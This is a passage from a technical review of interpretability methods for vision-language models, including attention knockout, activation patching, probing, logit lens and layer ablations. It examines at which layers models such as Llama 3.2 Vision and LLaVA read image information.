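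The main results for each model include only examples that the model answered correctly. Each model had about 2,000 of these per dataset, except LLaVA-1.5, which had only 400 on ChartQA. The models' ChartQA results therefore come from different questions, and LLaVA-1.5's questions are probably easier on average.

### Measuring the effect on a long answer

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which causes trouble when the answer is long. Suppose that blocking a link lowers the probability of every token by 5%. For an answer of 125 tokens, the average length on ChartQA, the probability of the whole answer falls by

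$$1-0.95^{125}=99.84\%.$$

Almost any intervention would look devastating by this measure. Saporita and colleagues therefore take the $L$-th root of the probability, where $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If $p$ is the answer's probability in the normal run and $\hat p$ its probability with the link blocked, the change in per cent is

$$\Delta=100\cdot\frac{\hat p^{1/L}-p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}} .$$

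In the example, $\Delta$ is −5%, the same as the change for each token. Without the root, the curves for Llama 3.2 Vision's captions and chains of thought lost most of their shape, but those for short answers showed the same patterns.

Taking the root amounts to averaging over tokens, so a small loss at every token and a large loss at one can give the same $\Delta$. If one token in a 20-token caption becomes a thousand times less likely and the rest don't change, $\Delta$ is −29%, the same as if every token lost 29% of its probability. In a 125-token answer, the same thousandfold loss at one token gives a $\Delta$ of only −5.4%.

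Saporita and colleagues say that the normalisation allows fair comparisons between tasks with answers of different lengths. That is true when the loss is spread evenly over the answer. But most words in a chain of thought can be guessed from the words around them, so $\Delta$ on ChartQA could be small even if the model completely fails to read the one number that matters. Comparing layers within a task is safer because the answers stay the same.

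### Where text positions read the image

In all three models, blocking the image-to-text link did most damage in the early to middle layers. The details differed.

| Model | Design | Where the image-to-text link mattered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | token-concatenation | two stages, beginning in the earliest layers |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | cross-attention | one stage, beginning in the first cross-attention layers |
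| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | token-concatenation | one stage, in the middle layers |

This is the most direct evidence so far that the early-layer claim holds for Llama 3.2 Vision. The text positions begin to use the image about as soon as they have access to it, even though they could have relied on later cross-attention layers instead of the first ones.

The comparison with LLaVA is less straightforward because LLaVA's earliest stage may be partly or wholly a side effect of the method. Blocking the image there inflates the attention weights on the remaining text. Results from Palacios and colleagues also cast doubt on this stage. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they blocked text positions from attending to the image in the first six layers and passed the image vectors through those layers unchanged. The model still kept more than 90% of the image's benefit, averaged over six benchmarks. When they did the same in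 a sliding window of five layers, the largest loss came around layer 8.

That kind of distortion can't arise in Llama 3.2 Vision because its cross-attention softmax contains no text. If the distortion explains the first of LLaVA's two stages, then LLaVA, like Llama 3.2 Vision, may have only one stage in which it takes useful information from the image. But Qwen2.5-VL also has one softmax for image and text and shows no early stage, so the distortion would have to depend on the language model. This is possible, given how much attention sinks vary between language models.

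Text in Qwen2.5-VL may start reading the image later because the language model first updates the image vectors. Palacios and colleagues found a clear example of such updating in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, a newer token-concatenation model. Blocking the text from reading the image between layers 6 and 12 did not hurt performance, but performance fell sharply when the image vectors also skipped those layers. The language model was apparently still processing the image before the text used it, a step that Llama 3.2 Vision does not have.

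Masking the whole image in a cross-attention layer leaves a text position with nothing to attend to, whereas in LLaVA it could still attend to text. The softmax is then undefined, so the software has to handle this case separately. If it sets the attention update to zero, the position receives no image information, as intended. But if it uses a very large negative number instead of $-\infty$, all image features can end up with equal weight, and the position receives their average. The experiment would then underestimate how much the model relies on the image. Software that also switches off the feed-forward step at such positions, as vLLM does, could make the estimate too high.

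Saporita and colleagues also did not substitute features from another image, so their curves can't separate the loss of information specific to the original image from the loss of whatever a layer adds for every image.

### Reads that continue in later layers

Blocking the image-to-last link gave different results. On captions, it substantially lowered the answer's probability in all three models, in layers above those where the text had combined with the image. The effect weakened in the last layers of LLaVA-1.5 but stayed about the same in those of Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL.

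This result counts against complete early absorption in Llama 3.2 Vision. If the earlier text positions already held all the image information needed for a caption, the last position could get it from them through self-attention, and blocking its direct access to the image in later layers would make little difference. The model continues to use the image directly in its upper layers as it produces each word. The result for the image-to-text link also holds, so text positions appear to take in image information from the first cross-attention layers on, and the position that predicts the next word appears to take in more later.

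On TextVQA, the last position also took information directly from the image after the text had combined with it. Saporita and colleagues attribute this to the fine detail needed to read writing in a picture. Answer length can't be the reason, because TextVQA answers are usually only a few words.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found that blocking the last position's direct access to the image in LLaVA-1.5-13B made almost no difference on GQA's questions about objects and their properties. The same blocking did matter in a study using TextVQA. The model and method are essentially the same in both studies, so the difference must come largely from the questions. A finding on GQA that "the image is absorbed early" may therefore not hold for tasks that involve reading text, even in the same model.

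In Llama 3.2 Vision, only one text layer follows the last cross-attention layer, so late reads at earlier text positions have little chance to affect the answer. The image-to-text effect would therefore fade towards the top of the network even if every text position kept reading the image, so the fading alone doesn't show that the model has stopped using it. The image-to-last curve is better for detecting late reads.

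Once a model has generated the first few words of a caption, the "text" in the image-to-text link includes those words as well as the prompt. Blocking the link presumably affects both, so the drop can't show whether the model took in the image through the prompt, before the caption began, or through the caption's earlier words.

#### Chains of thought

When Saporita and colleagues analysed the complete chain of thought for ChartQA answers, the models depended heavily on the text-to-last link, though image information contributed throughout. When they supplied the finished reasoning as part of the input and measured only the final answer, the image-to-text effect became much smaller in every model and almost disappeared in Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL.

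The second result is not surprising. One of Llama 3.2 Vision's answers ends its reasoning by giving the largest yellow bar "a value of 72" and then states the final answer, 72. For that last step, the model only has to copy a number from the text it has already written, which it processes again from its first layer. It no longer needs the image at this point, regardless of the depth at which it read the image earlier.

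#### Which words need the image

Saporita and colleagues also applied the measure to individual words, with $L$ as the number of tokens in the word. They kept only words above the 90th percentile of frequency in each dataset. The table shows how much blocking the image-to-text link lowered the probability of some of these words in Llama 3.2 Vision.

| Word in captions | Drop | Word in chart answers | Drop |
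|---|---|---|---|
| showcasing | 79.5% | examine | 76.9% |
| setting | 79.2% | look | 69.9% |
| features | 65.0% | arrange | 64.4% |
| depicts | 4.7% | at | 5.2% |
| of | 3.5% | of | 3.2% |
| image | 0.3% | need | 2.6% |

The words at the bottom are easy to explain, because Llama 3.2 Vision often begins a caption with "The image depicts" whatever the picture shows, and grammar largely determines where "of" goes.

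Saporita and colleagues conclude that words for spatial, temporal and procedural relations depend strongly on the image. The list only partly supports this. "Situated", which lost 63.8%, describes where something is, but "showcasing" describes little in a picture. The model uses "examine" and "look" almost interchangeably when it tells the reader to examine the chart or look at the bar graph. Blocking the image could make one of these words less likely only because it makes the other more likely. A fall in the probability of an exact word therefore doesn't show that its meaning came from the image.

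Names of particular objects are missing from the list, perhaps because of the frequency filter. A word like "toucan" probably depends on the image more than any word in the table, but it appears in few captions.

The average over a whole answer needs to be read carefully because a caption's $\Delta$ combines words that lose most of their probability with words that lose almost none.

### Nine layers, one or two reads

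In LLaVA, a nine-layer window blocks access to the image at nine layers. In Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, the cross-attention layers are five apart, so the same window blocks access at only one or two. A window centred on layer 8 runs from layer 4 to layer 12 and blocks access only at layer 8. A window centred on any layer from 4 to 7 blocks access at layers 3 and 8.

The curve for an image link has 40 points, one per layer, but they come from only 15 distinct interventions. Eight of these block access to the image at one cross-attention layer, and seven block it at two neighbouring cross-attention layers. Between one cross-attention layer and the next, four consecutive points repeat the same intervention. This repetition depends only on the positions of the cross-attention layers, not on what the model has learned.

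The curve can therefore show a drop at layers 0, 1 and 2, which have no access to the image, because windows centred there include layer 3. Such a drop should be described as fusion beginning in the first cross-attention layers, not at layer 0.

Wide windows can also make two stages look like one. Suppose the reads at layers 3 and 13 are important and the read at layer 8 is not. Of all the windows centred on layers 0 to 17, only the one centred on layer 8 misses both important reads. The curve would look like one stage with a single odd point in the middle. This effect could in principle explain why Saporita and colleagues found one stage in Llama 3.2 Vision and two in LLaVA.

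They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 Vision with other window widths, using TextVQA and COCO. The next table shows how many reads each width blocks, except in the first and last few layers, where part of the window falls outside the network.

| Window width | Reads blocked |
|---|---|
| 3 layers | none or one |
| 5 layers | one |
| 7 layers | one or two |
| 9 layers | one or two |
| 11 layers | two or three |
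| 15 layers | three |

The overall pattern was the same at every width, and the drops grew as the windows widened. Windows of three and five layers never block more than one read, so an unimportant read at layer 8 should have produced a visible gap there. The similar pattern at these widths makes it more likely that Llama 3.2 Vision has a single stage on these two tasks.

Saporita and colleagues preferred a window of nine layers because windows of three or five mainly show local effects, while 11 or 15 suppress too much of the exchange between image and text. Nine layers is a sensible compromise for LLaVA, where neighbouring layers can compensate for one another. For Llama 3.2 Vision, a window of five is more informative because it isolates one read of the image at a time. The nine-layer curve gives the same information at points that fall exactly on a cross-attention layer, where only that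 layer's read is missing.

The size of the drop in each curve is harder to compare across models, because a larger drop could partly reflect a larger share of blocked reads. A nine-layer window blocks 23% of the reads in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 32% in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Llama 3.2 Vision, it blocks 13% or 25%, depending on where it is centred.

The restriction to correct answers seems to matter less. Saporita and colleagues repeated the TextVQA experiment on questions each model had answered wrongly and found the same patterns in all three models. They conclude that the errors don't come from a breakdown in how the models combine image and text. The check covers only one dataset and compares broad patterns, so the models could still have taken information from the wrong part of the image at the usual layers.

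### One blocked window or no image from there on

Even with the ideal window, this experiment is no substitute for a cut-off test, because the model keeps its reads after the window.

Fan and colleagues measured the difference in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Skipping image processing at layer 20 alone lowered the GQA score from 61.95 to 61.66, while discarding the image tokens from layer 20 onwards lowered it to 59.13. The model therefore still gained nearly three points from the image in those later layers, although the first result alone would suggest that the image no longer mattered by layer 20.

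Something similar could happen in Llama 3.2 Vision. Blocking any one late cross-attention layer might cause only a small drop, even if blocking all of them together would cause a large one. A large drop from blocking layer 3 shows that the normal model relies on the image information it reads there, but not that this information would be enough without the other cross-attention layers.

Palacios and colleagues came closest to running a cut-off test on a cross-attention model. They progressively switched off cross-attention layers in Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, starting from either the input or the output, and also compared the middle layers with the rest. The middle 11 of the model's 20 cross-attention layers, at indices 13 to 63, were enough for a normal score.

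In that setting, the model could not read the image at layers 3 and 8 or after layer 63, so it ran the last 29 of its 80 text layers without further access to the image. Its overall score did not drop. With only the other nine cross-attention layers active, two at the bottom and seven at the top, the model kept less than half of that score.

In the 90B model, the very first reads are therefore not necessary, and they are not sufficient even with the late reads added. This need not conflict with the early start in the 11B model, because the two models have very different depths. The first two reads in the 90B model come after three and seven of its 80 text layers, or 4% and 9% of the depth. In the 11B model, they come at 9% and 22%. The second read in the 11B model thus corresponds in relative depth to the fourth or fifth in the 90B model, which is within the range that Palacios and colleagues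 found to be sufficient.

Removing layers from a trained network can damage it in ways unrelated to the image, but such damage probably doesn't fully explain the low score without the middle layers. Palacios and colleagues compared benchmarks by image reliance, the share of the score that several other models lose without the image. The middle cross-attention layers had a greater advantage over the rest on benchmarks with higher image reliance. General damage should also have affected questions that need no image.

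The success of the middle layers also doesn't contradict the late reads in *FG-TRACER*. $\Delta$ reflects how likely each word is, while an overall benchmark score mostly reflects whether the answer is right. A word whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7 is still the model's first choice, so the fall may not affect the score. The late reads also stood out for captions and for writing in photographs, and an average over many benchmarks can hide a loss on either. They may also matter more in the 11B model, which reads the image at eight layers instead of 20.

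No one seems to have published a cut-off test of the 11B model. Its knockout curves can show that it uses its early reads and, for some tasks, its late ones, but they can't show how well it would do with the early reads alone.

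## Restoring and decoding internal states

Activation patching can also start from a corrupted image. A researcher copies one internal state from a normal run into the corrupted run and measures how much of the original answer returns. In a cross-attention model, the first difficulty is deciding where to corrupt the image.

### Causal tracing in BLIP

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of experiment on BLIP, an earlier model with cross-attention, in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. In BLIP's version for question answering, an image encoder produces 577 patch vectors, and a 12-layer question encoder reads them through cross-attention while processing the question. A 12-layer answer decoder then generates the answer from the question encoder's output, without direct access to the patch vectors.

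They used questions about colour, which BLIP answered correctly 80% of the time. To spoil the image, they multiplied the patch vectors by random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. They then restored one state at a time, for one layer $L$ and one token $T$, and computed the share of the lost probability that came back:

$$\Gamma_{L,T}=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{corrupt}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

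Only the last layer of the question encoder had a large effect on average over 200 questions. The last three layers mattered most in the answer decoder. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process image and question separately until the last layer, or that the last layers might override what earlier ones contribute.

The second explanation is more plausible because the noise stays in the patch vectors throughout the run. After a clean state is restored at layer 4, the question encoder attends to the noisy image again in the layers above, and each of these layers can undo the repair. A state restored in the last layer goes straight to the answer decoder. The method would therefore favour late layers even if BLIP normally absorbed the colour of an animal at layer 2. Restoring one token at a time adds to the problem because the other tokens still carry the effects of the noise.

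### Where to corrupt the image

In LLaVA, adding noise to the image tokens before the first layer corrupts the model's only source of image information. Restoring the vectors at the image positions at layer 10 gives every later layer clean image information again. A cross-attention model has no image positions, so neither step has an exact equivalent. In Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, noise can be added in at least five places, each of which makes for a different experiment.

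| Where the noise goes | What it affects | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| pixels | all eight reads | the encoder has to process an abnormal picture |
| partway up the encoder | part of each image feature | vectors from earlier encoder layers stay clean |
| projected image features | all eight reads | the features may be unlike any from training |
| keys and values of one cross-attention layer | one read | the other seven still supply the image |
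| placeholder token in the text | text positions | the placeholder holds no image content at the input |

The projected image features are the closest match to LLaVA's image tokens at layer 0, because every cross-attention read depends on them. But restoring the output of the cross-attention layer at index 3 gives the text positions one clean read, followed by seven noisy ones. To restore the image for all later layers, an experimenter would have to give those layers the clean features. This would be a late-start test, except that the early layers would read noisy features instead of no image.

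Researchers can use a second image instead of noise, which avoids feeding the model abnormal vectors. Tartaglini and colleagues did this inside the image encoders of Llama 3.2 Vision, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3. They took pairs of similar scatter plots and copied the encoder's vectors for the patches containing data points from the first plot into the second. The intervention succeeded if the model then gave the first plot's answer.

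Copying only the patches with data points succeeded every time when done before the first encoder layer, but became less effective in deeper layers. There, copying the whole layer consistently worked better than copying either those patches or the remaining ones. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the encoder spreads the relevant information across patches.

The way Llama 3.2 Vision builds image features may be a simpler explanation for part of the decline. Each feature joins vectors from six encoder layers, and a swap at the 25th layer comes too late to change four of them, so the language model receives vectors from both pictures. It may keep its original answer because it still has the original picture's early vectors, regardless of how the encoder distributes information.

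### Grounding components in Llama 3.2 Vision

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, patched the language layers of five models, including Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, to find which components lead a model to report objects that aren't in the picture. For each model they used 1,000 questions from the adversarial part of POPE, where the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

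Each question required three kinds of run. The clean run was normal. In the corrupt run, they added Gaussian noise to all visual tokens "at layer 0", with three times the standard deviation of the clean visual embeddings. Accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. In the patched runs, they kept the noise but restored one component to its clean value. A component $C$ is the attention part or the feed-forward part of one layer $L$, so Llama 3.2 Vision has 80 of them. If $\Delta$ is the score (logit) of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, the component's indirect effect is

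$$\mathrm{IE}(L,C)=\Delta_{\text{patched}}(L,C)-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}} .$$

They normalised this by the total effect of the noise, $\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}}$, and compared the results for correct answers with those for hallucinated ones. The comparison uses Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by their typical spread:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{\text{correct}}-\text{mean}_{\text{hallucinated}}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

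Liu, Zhong and colleagues counted a component as significant if $|d|$ exceeded 0.3 and the difference had a $p$-value below 0.05 after correction for multiple tests. They assigned components with a positive $d$ to a "visual grounding pathway" and those with a negative $d$ to a "hallucination pathway".

Llama 3.2 Vision had 31 significant components, 11 for grounding and 20 for hallucination. The attention part of layer 3 had the largest positive effect, $d=+0.91$. Liu, Zhong and colleagues identify layer 3 as a cross-attention layer, which matches the model's configuration. It is the first layer that can read the image, so the result seems to fit the early reads that Saporita and colleagues found by blocking attention.

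However, Liu, Zhong and colleagues report that grounding components lie mostly at middle to late depth across the five models. The table lists the three components with the largest $d$ in each model and their relative depths.

| Model | Strongest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | layer 0, feed-forward (0%) | layer 23, feed-forward (66%) | layer 33, feed-forward (94%) |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | layer 20, feed-forward (65%) | layer 18, feed-forward (58%) | layer 17, feed-forward (55%) |
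| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | layer 3, attention (8%) | layer 12, attention (31%) | layer 1, feed-forward (3%) |
| InternVL3-8B | layer 22, feed-forward (81%) | layer 20, feed-forward (74%) | layer 19, feed-forward (70%) |
| InternVL3-14B | layer 35, feed-forward (74%) | layer 32, feed-forward (68%) | layer 0, feed-forward (0%) |

Llama 3.2 Vision is the only model whose top three all lie in the first third of the network, and the only one whose top three include attention components.

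The evidence for a pattern shared by all the models is weak, because it rests on statistical tests that found no significant difference between pairs of models in where the two kinds of component lie. With so few components per model, the tests could easily miss a real difference. When Liu, Zhong and colleagues compared effect sizes at matching depths, the correlations between Llama 3.2 Vision, the cross-attention model, and three of the other models were −0.33, −0.20 and +0.06. The general tendency towards middle and late layers is therefore weak evidence about the cross-attention model.

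### A large effect before the first read

The third entry for Llama 3.2 Vision is hard to explain. The feed-forward part of layer 1 has $d=+0.86$, nearly as high as the value for the first cross-attention layer. But in the configuration on Hugging Face, layer 1 comes before all the cross-attention layers, which are where image information enters the model.

If the noise were in the image features, the clean and corrupt runs would have identical text representations up to layer 3. Restoring layer 1 would then replace a vector with a copy of itself, so its indirect effect would be zero for every question and could not reach a $d$ of 0.86.

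The description of the method doesn't resolve this. According to the paper's appendix, noise was added to "all visual token positions at layer 0", and separate adapters handled the differences between architectures. The appendix doesn't define a visual token position for Llama 3.2 Vision. If the adapter added noise to the placeholder token, or to other text positions, layer 1 could have an effect because its input would be damaged. The adapter might also have labelled the components differently from the configuration, although the reported depths match the usual numbering from 0 to 39.

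The fall to 50% accuracy doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, so a model that always answers "no" scores 50%. It might do that because it lacks information from the image or because noise has disrupted its processing of the question.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues describe the layer 3 result as an "architectural sanity check" on their classification, but layer 1 fails the same check. Until it is clear where the noise was added, the layer 3 result is at best weak support for early reading.

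### What the effect size compares

Even with the noise in the right place, $d$ would not measure how much image information a component carries. Suppose restoring one component recovers half of the total effect on every question, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. Its $d$ is zero, and it counts as neither grounding nor hallucination. Suppose another component recovers 5% of the total effect on correct answers and 2% on hallucinated ones, with a spread of 3%. Its $d$ is 1, higher than any in Llama 3.2 Vision, although it carries far less image information than the first. A ranking by $d$ therefore can't show at which layers most of the image information enters.

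The yes-or-no format creates another ambiguity. In the comparison Liu, Zhong and colleagues describe, the object is always absent, so a correct answer is always "no" and a hallucinated one is always "yes". A component that pushes the model towards one of these words for reasons unrelated to the picture could be mistaken for part of either pathway.

Their main intervention also seems to make the model more likely to answer "no". Halving the output of the 20 hallucination components in Llama 3.2 Vision cut the hallucination rate from 18.4% to 4.4%, while accuracy hardly changed, from 84.8% to 84.6%. If half of the questions are about objects that are present, these figures imply that the model went from missing about 12% of present objects to missing about 26%.

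When all 11 grounding components were silenced, accuracy fell to 50% and the model answered "no" to every question. Halving their output reduced accuracy only from 81% to 79%. The model needs these components for the task, but the experiment lacks a control that completely silences 11 random components. Silencing some random sets might also break the model, since removing a whole feed-forward or attention step can damage its processing of text.

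Liu, Zhong and colleagues also restored all the grounding components at once. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the joint effect on correct answers was 22% of the sum of the absolute values of the individual effects. They interpret this as redundancy, meaning that the components carry overlapping information. Redundancy would matter for the early-layer claim because a later component could make up for a missing early one. But the percentage could be low without any overlap, because about 39% of the individual effects were not positive, and effects of opposite sign partly cancel. For example, two independent components with effects of +3 and −2 have a joint effect of +1, which is 20% of the sum of their absolute values.

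### Decoding chart coordinates

Linear probes leave the model's computation unchanged, so they avoid the problem of where to corrupt the image. Tartaglini and colleagues used them to find where models lose the positions of data points in scatter plots. The plots contain up to 16 points on an 8-by-8 grid, and each point has a unique combination of shape and colour.

For each layer, they trained 16 probes, one for each kind of point, on 1,200 plots. The probe for the red square, for example, predicted its $x$ and $y$ coordinates. The 400 test plots used combinations of coordinates that did not appear in the training plots. In the encoder, each probe received the vectors of all 1,601 patches, joined end to end. In the language layers, it received the vectors of all the prompt's tokens.

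Tartaglini and colleagues report results for the encoder layers that supply the language model, which in Llama 3.2 Vision are the six whose outputs form the image features. The probes on these layers found the positions with 100% accuracy in all three models. In the language layers, the results differed:

- In Llama 3.2 Vision, accuracy rose gradually, with a noticeable jump after the first cross-attention layer, but never reached the encoder's level.
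- In LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy dropped sharply and did not recover.
- In InternVL3, accuracy stayed relatively high.

The jump in Llama 3.2 Vision is good evidence that the first read brings in usable detail. The three text layers before it are a built-in control because two plots with the same question produce identical vectors there. The gradual rise afterwards suggests that one read isn't enough, but it has two possible causes. Later cross-attention layers may add coordinates that the first one missed, or the text layers may rearrange existing information into a form that a linear probe can use. Retraining the probes with every read after layer 3 blocked would distinguish between these causes.

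#### Was the information lost?

Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the transfer from the image encoder to the language model. But their comparison between probes probably makes the information loss look larger than it is. In the encoder, each patch has a fixed place in the probe's input, so detecting a red square in a particular slot already reveals its coordinates. The prompt's tokens have no such link to places in the picture, so the language model has to represent position another way.

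The encoder's probe also receives a larger input, with 1,601 vectors of length 1,280, or about two million numbers. A prompt of 125 tokens would supply 512,000, about a quarter as many.

The results for distances between points are more extreme. Probes on the encoder were again 100% accurate, but probes on Llama 3.2 Vision's language layers failed to predict distances effectively. This doesn't necessarily mean that information was lost either, because the model has little need to compute a distance before it starts to answer. It wrote out coordinates in all its answers to distance questions and usually applied the distance formula to them. The probes covered only the prompt, but the model can get the coordinates directly from the image while it generates the answer.

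The model's answers give better evidence of a bottleneck. When asked to list every point, Llama 3.2 Vision got 91% of the coordinates right on the simplest plots but only 20% on the most crowded ones. Supplying the correct coordinates improved its answers on most tasks but not on distance questions, where arithmetic errors probably contribute to the wrong answers.

Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the architecture itself limits the models. Their fine-tuning results partly contradict this for Llama 3.2 Vision. After training on 100,000 examples, its accuracy on position questions rose from 63.9% to 91.7%, and on counting from 63.5% to 99.3%. The fine-tuned model has the same eight cross-attention layers in the same places, so this design can deliver much more detail than it did with the original weights. (The training changed all the model's weights, including the encoder's, so it doesn't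 show which part improved.)

### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

Liu, Zhong and colleagues checked their two pathways by using the logit lens to measure how far each layer shifted the score at the last position towards the correct answer. On hallucinated answers, they expected grounding layers to shift the score away from the correct answer and hallucination layers to shift it towards the correct answer. The two kinds of layer differed significantly in the four token-concatenation models but not in Llama 3.2 Vision ($d=-0.18$, $p=0.43$), where both shifted the score towards the correct answer.

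They suggest that the cross-attention layers interrupt the gradual build-up of the answer that the logit lens tracks. This explanation is not very convincing, because cross-attention layers add to the same residual stream as the text layers, and a researcher can apply the lens after any of them. The depth of the components may matter more. Llama 3.2 Vision's strongest grounding components are in early layers, and *VisLens* (2026), a paper on finding small objects in large images, notes that the plain logit lens is unreliable there because the output matrix fits only the final layer's representations.

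More generally, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, the lens can miss information that later layers rely on, because that information may never appear among the top-ranked tokens. For example, a text position could hold the location of a cup in a form that later layers use but that doesn't raise the score of any particular word.

Sparse autoencoders could give a fuller picture. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an internal vector $x$ as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set:

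$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $f(x)$ at zero. Researchers can often interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides sparse autoencoders for the text-only Llama 3.1 8B, but no one seems to have published any for Llama 3.2 Vision.

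The existing autoencoders might still be useful, because Meta kept the language model's weights frozen while it trained the cross-attention layers. A researcher could ask the same question about two images and compare the active features just after each cross-attention layer. Features that differ after layer 3 would show what the first cross-attention layer added. New differences after layer 8 could come from the second cross-attention layer or from the text layers in between. The autoencoders have never processed vectors containing image information from cross-attention, so the researcher would first have to check that the reconstruction $\hat x$ still closely matches the input $x$.

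## Changing where and how the image enters

Researchers can also study when a model needs the image by rebuilding it so that only certain layers can access the image. If they train the rebuilt model, it can adapt to this restriction, which a model in a blocking experiment cannot do.

### How many reads Flamingo needs

Alayrac and colleagues trained versions of Flamingo-3B with fewer cross-attention blocks, using smaller batches and a shorter training schedule than they used for the final model. They tested each version with four worked examples in the prompt. COCO and VATEX test captioning of photographs and videos, respectively. VQAv2 and MSVDQA test question answering about photographs and videos, and OKVQA uses questions that also require outside knowledge. The number of reads in the table follows from the model's 24 text layers.

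| Cross-attention block | Reads | Parameters | Time per training step | COCO | OKVQA | VQAv2 | MSVDQA | VATEX | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at every layer | 24 | 3.2B | 1.74 s | 86.5 | 42.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 53.4 | 70.7 |
| at every 2nd layer | 12 | 2.6B | 1.24 s | 83.7 | 41.0 | 55.8 | 34.5 | 49.7 | 68.2 |
| at every 4th layer | 6 | 2.3B | 1.02 s | 82.3 | 42.7 | 55.1 | 34.6 | 50.8 | 68.8 |
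| once, in the middle | 1 | 2.0B | 0.87 s | 71.5 | 38.1 | 50.2 | 29.1 | 42.3 | 59.8 |

The version with six reads scores almost as well as the one with 24 and takes 41% less time per step. The version with 12 scores slightly lower than the one with six, so differences of half a point or so are probably noise. Going from six reads to one lowers the score by nine points. Caption scores are the best measure of how much image information is missing, because a caption written without the picture would score close to zero. With one read, the COCO score falls by 17% and the VATEX score by 21%.

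A single cross-attention block was therefore not enough for Flamingo-3B, although that version also has 1.2 billion fewer parameters. Another of Alayrac and colleagues' variants helps separate the effect of the number of blocks from that of parameter count. It has a plainer cross-attention layer at every text layer and 2.4 billion parameters in total, and it scored 66.9. So 24 plain layers did no better than six gated blocks in a model of about the same size. There is no similar control for the single block, such as one much larger block in the middle.

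The single read also comes after half of the text layers have run, so its score is weak evidence of how well one early read could work. An early read would leave more layers to process the image information, but its queries would contain less information about the question.

In another variant, called grafting, the image enters very late. The language model runs to the end without it, and a stack of new self-attention and cross-attention layers on top then processes the image. Grafting scored 63.1 overall, higher than the version with a single read in the middle. Its largest proportional loss was on OKVQA, where it fell by 14% to 36.1, below the single-read version's 38.1. On COCO it lost only 8%. The OKVQA loss was probably larger because the frozen language model holds most of the outside knowledge, and it can't retrieve facts about a pictured object if the image arrives after its last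 layer. Grafting also differs in other ways, since all the new layers start from scratch, but the pattern suggests that answering factual questions requires the image earlier than captioning does.

### Freezing the image vectors

The other experiments start from token-concatenation models and remove some of their differences from cross-attention models. In *ShortV*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stopped updating the vectors at image positions in selected layers, but text positions could still attend to them.

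To choose the layers, they froze the image vectors in one layer at a time and measured how much the model's prediction changed:

$$\mathrm{LC}_\ell=\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p\,\Vert\,p^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the unmodified model's distribution over the next token, $p^{(\ell)}$ is the distribution with the image frozen in layer $\ell$, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. They averaged the divergence over 40 examples and froze the image in the layers with the lowest values. The last layer always scores zero, because no later layer can use its changes to the image.

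Without any retraining, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 99.0% of its average score when image updates were frozen in 19 of its 32 layers (0, 2, 3, 12 and 17 to 31). It kept 92.2% with 24 layers frozen and 81.2% with 28. The choice of layers matters, since freezing these 19 lowered the GQA score from 61.9 to 60.9, while freezing 19 random ones lowered it to 56.1. The image updates that this model depends on are therefore mostly in layers 4 to 16.

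On its own, this result concerns only updates to the image tokens, because the text could still read the image in all 32 layers. But Yuan and colleagues also tested Visual Tokens Withdrawal, Lin and colleagues' method of removing the image tokens halfway through the model, on the same models. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, it removes them from layers 20 to 39. ShortV freezes the image tokens in those 20 layers and four earlier ones, but the text can still read them. That is ShortV's main advantage in those layers. In the 7B model, the layers affected by the two methods differ only slightly.

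| Model | Change | GQA | VQAv2 | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 61.9 | 76.5 | 1510.7 |
| | image frozen in 19 layers | 60.9 | 75.7 | 1503.1 |
| | image removed halfway | 55.1 | 66.3 | 1497.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | none | 63.3 | 78.0 | 1531.3 |
| | image frozen in 24 layers | 62.0 | 77.2 | 1535.9 |
| | image removed halfway | 60.6 | 75.3 | 1533.0 |

On MME, the late reads make almost no difference, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' result. On VQAv2, the 7B model loses ten points without the late reads, but less than one point when only the updates stop. Removing the image also shifts some attention weight onto the text, but the image gets little attention in the upper layers, so this shift is unlikely to explain the ten-point loss.

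So the original LLaVA-1.5-7B uses its late reads, at least on some short-answer benchmarks. The halfway point looked safe partly because of the benchmarks researchers chose. Scores stayed the same on MME, which needs only a yes or no, and on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMBench and SEED-Bench. In GQA and VQAv2, the model has to produce the answer itself. The late reads may help with that, though the benchmarks differ in other ways too.

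### Reading at eight layers

ViCA, a method by Liu, Wu and colleagues, freezes the image vectors in every layer and also limits reads to a few layers. The researchers compared the text vectors before and after each read and kept the layers where the read changed them most. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these were layers 0, 1, 7 to 11 and 14. They then trained the model from the start of LLaVA's two-stage procedure, on the same data as the original.

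| Model | Layers that can read the image | Average score kept |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-3B | 0, 1, 14, 15, 18, 19, 21, 22, 23 (of 32) | 98.7% |
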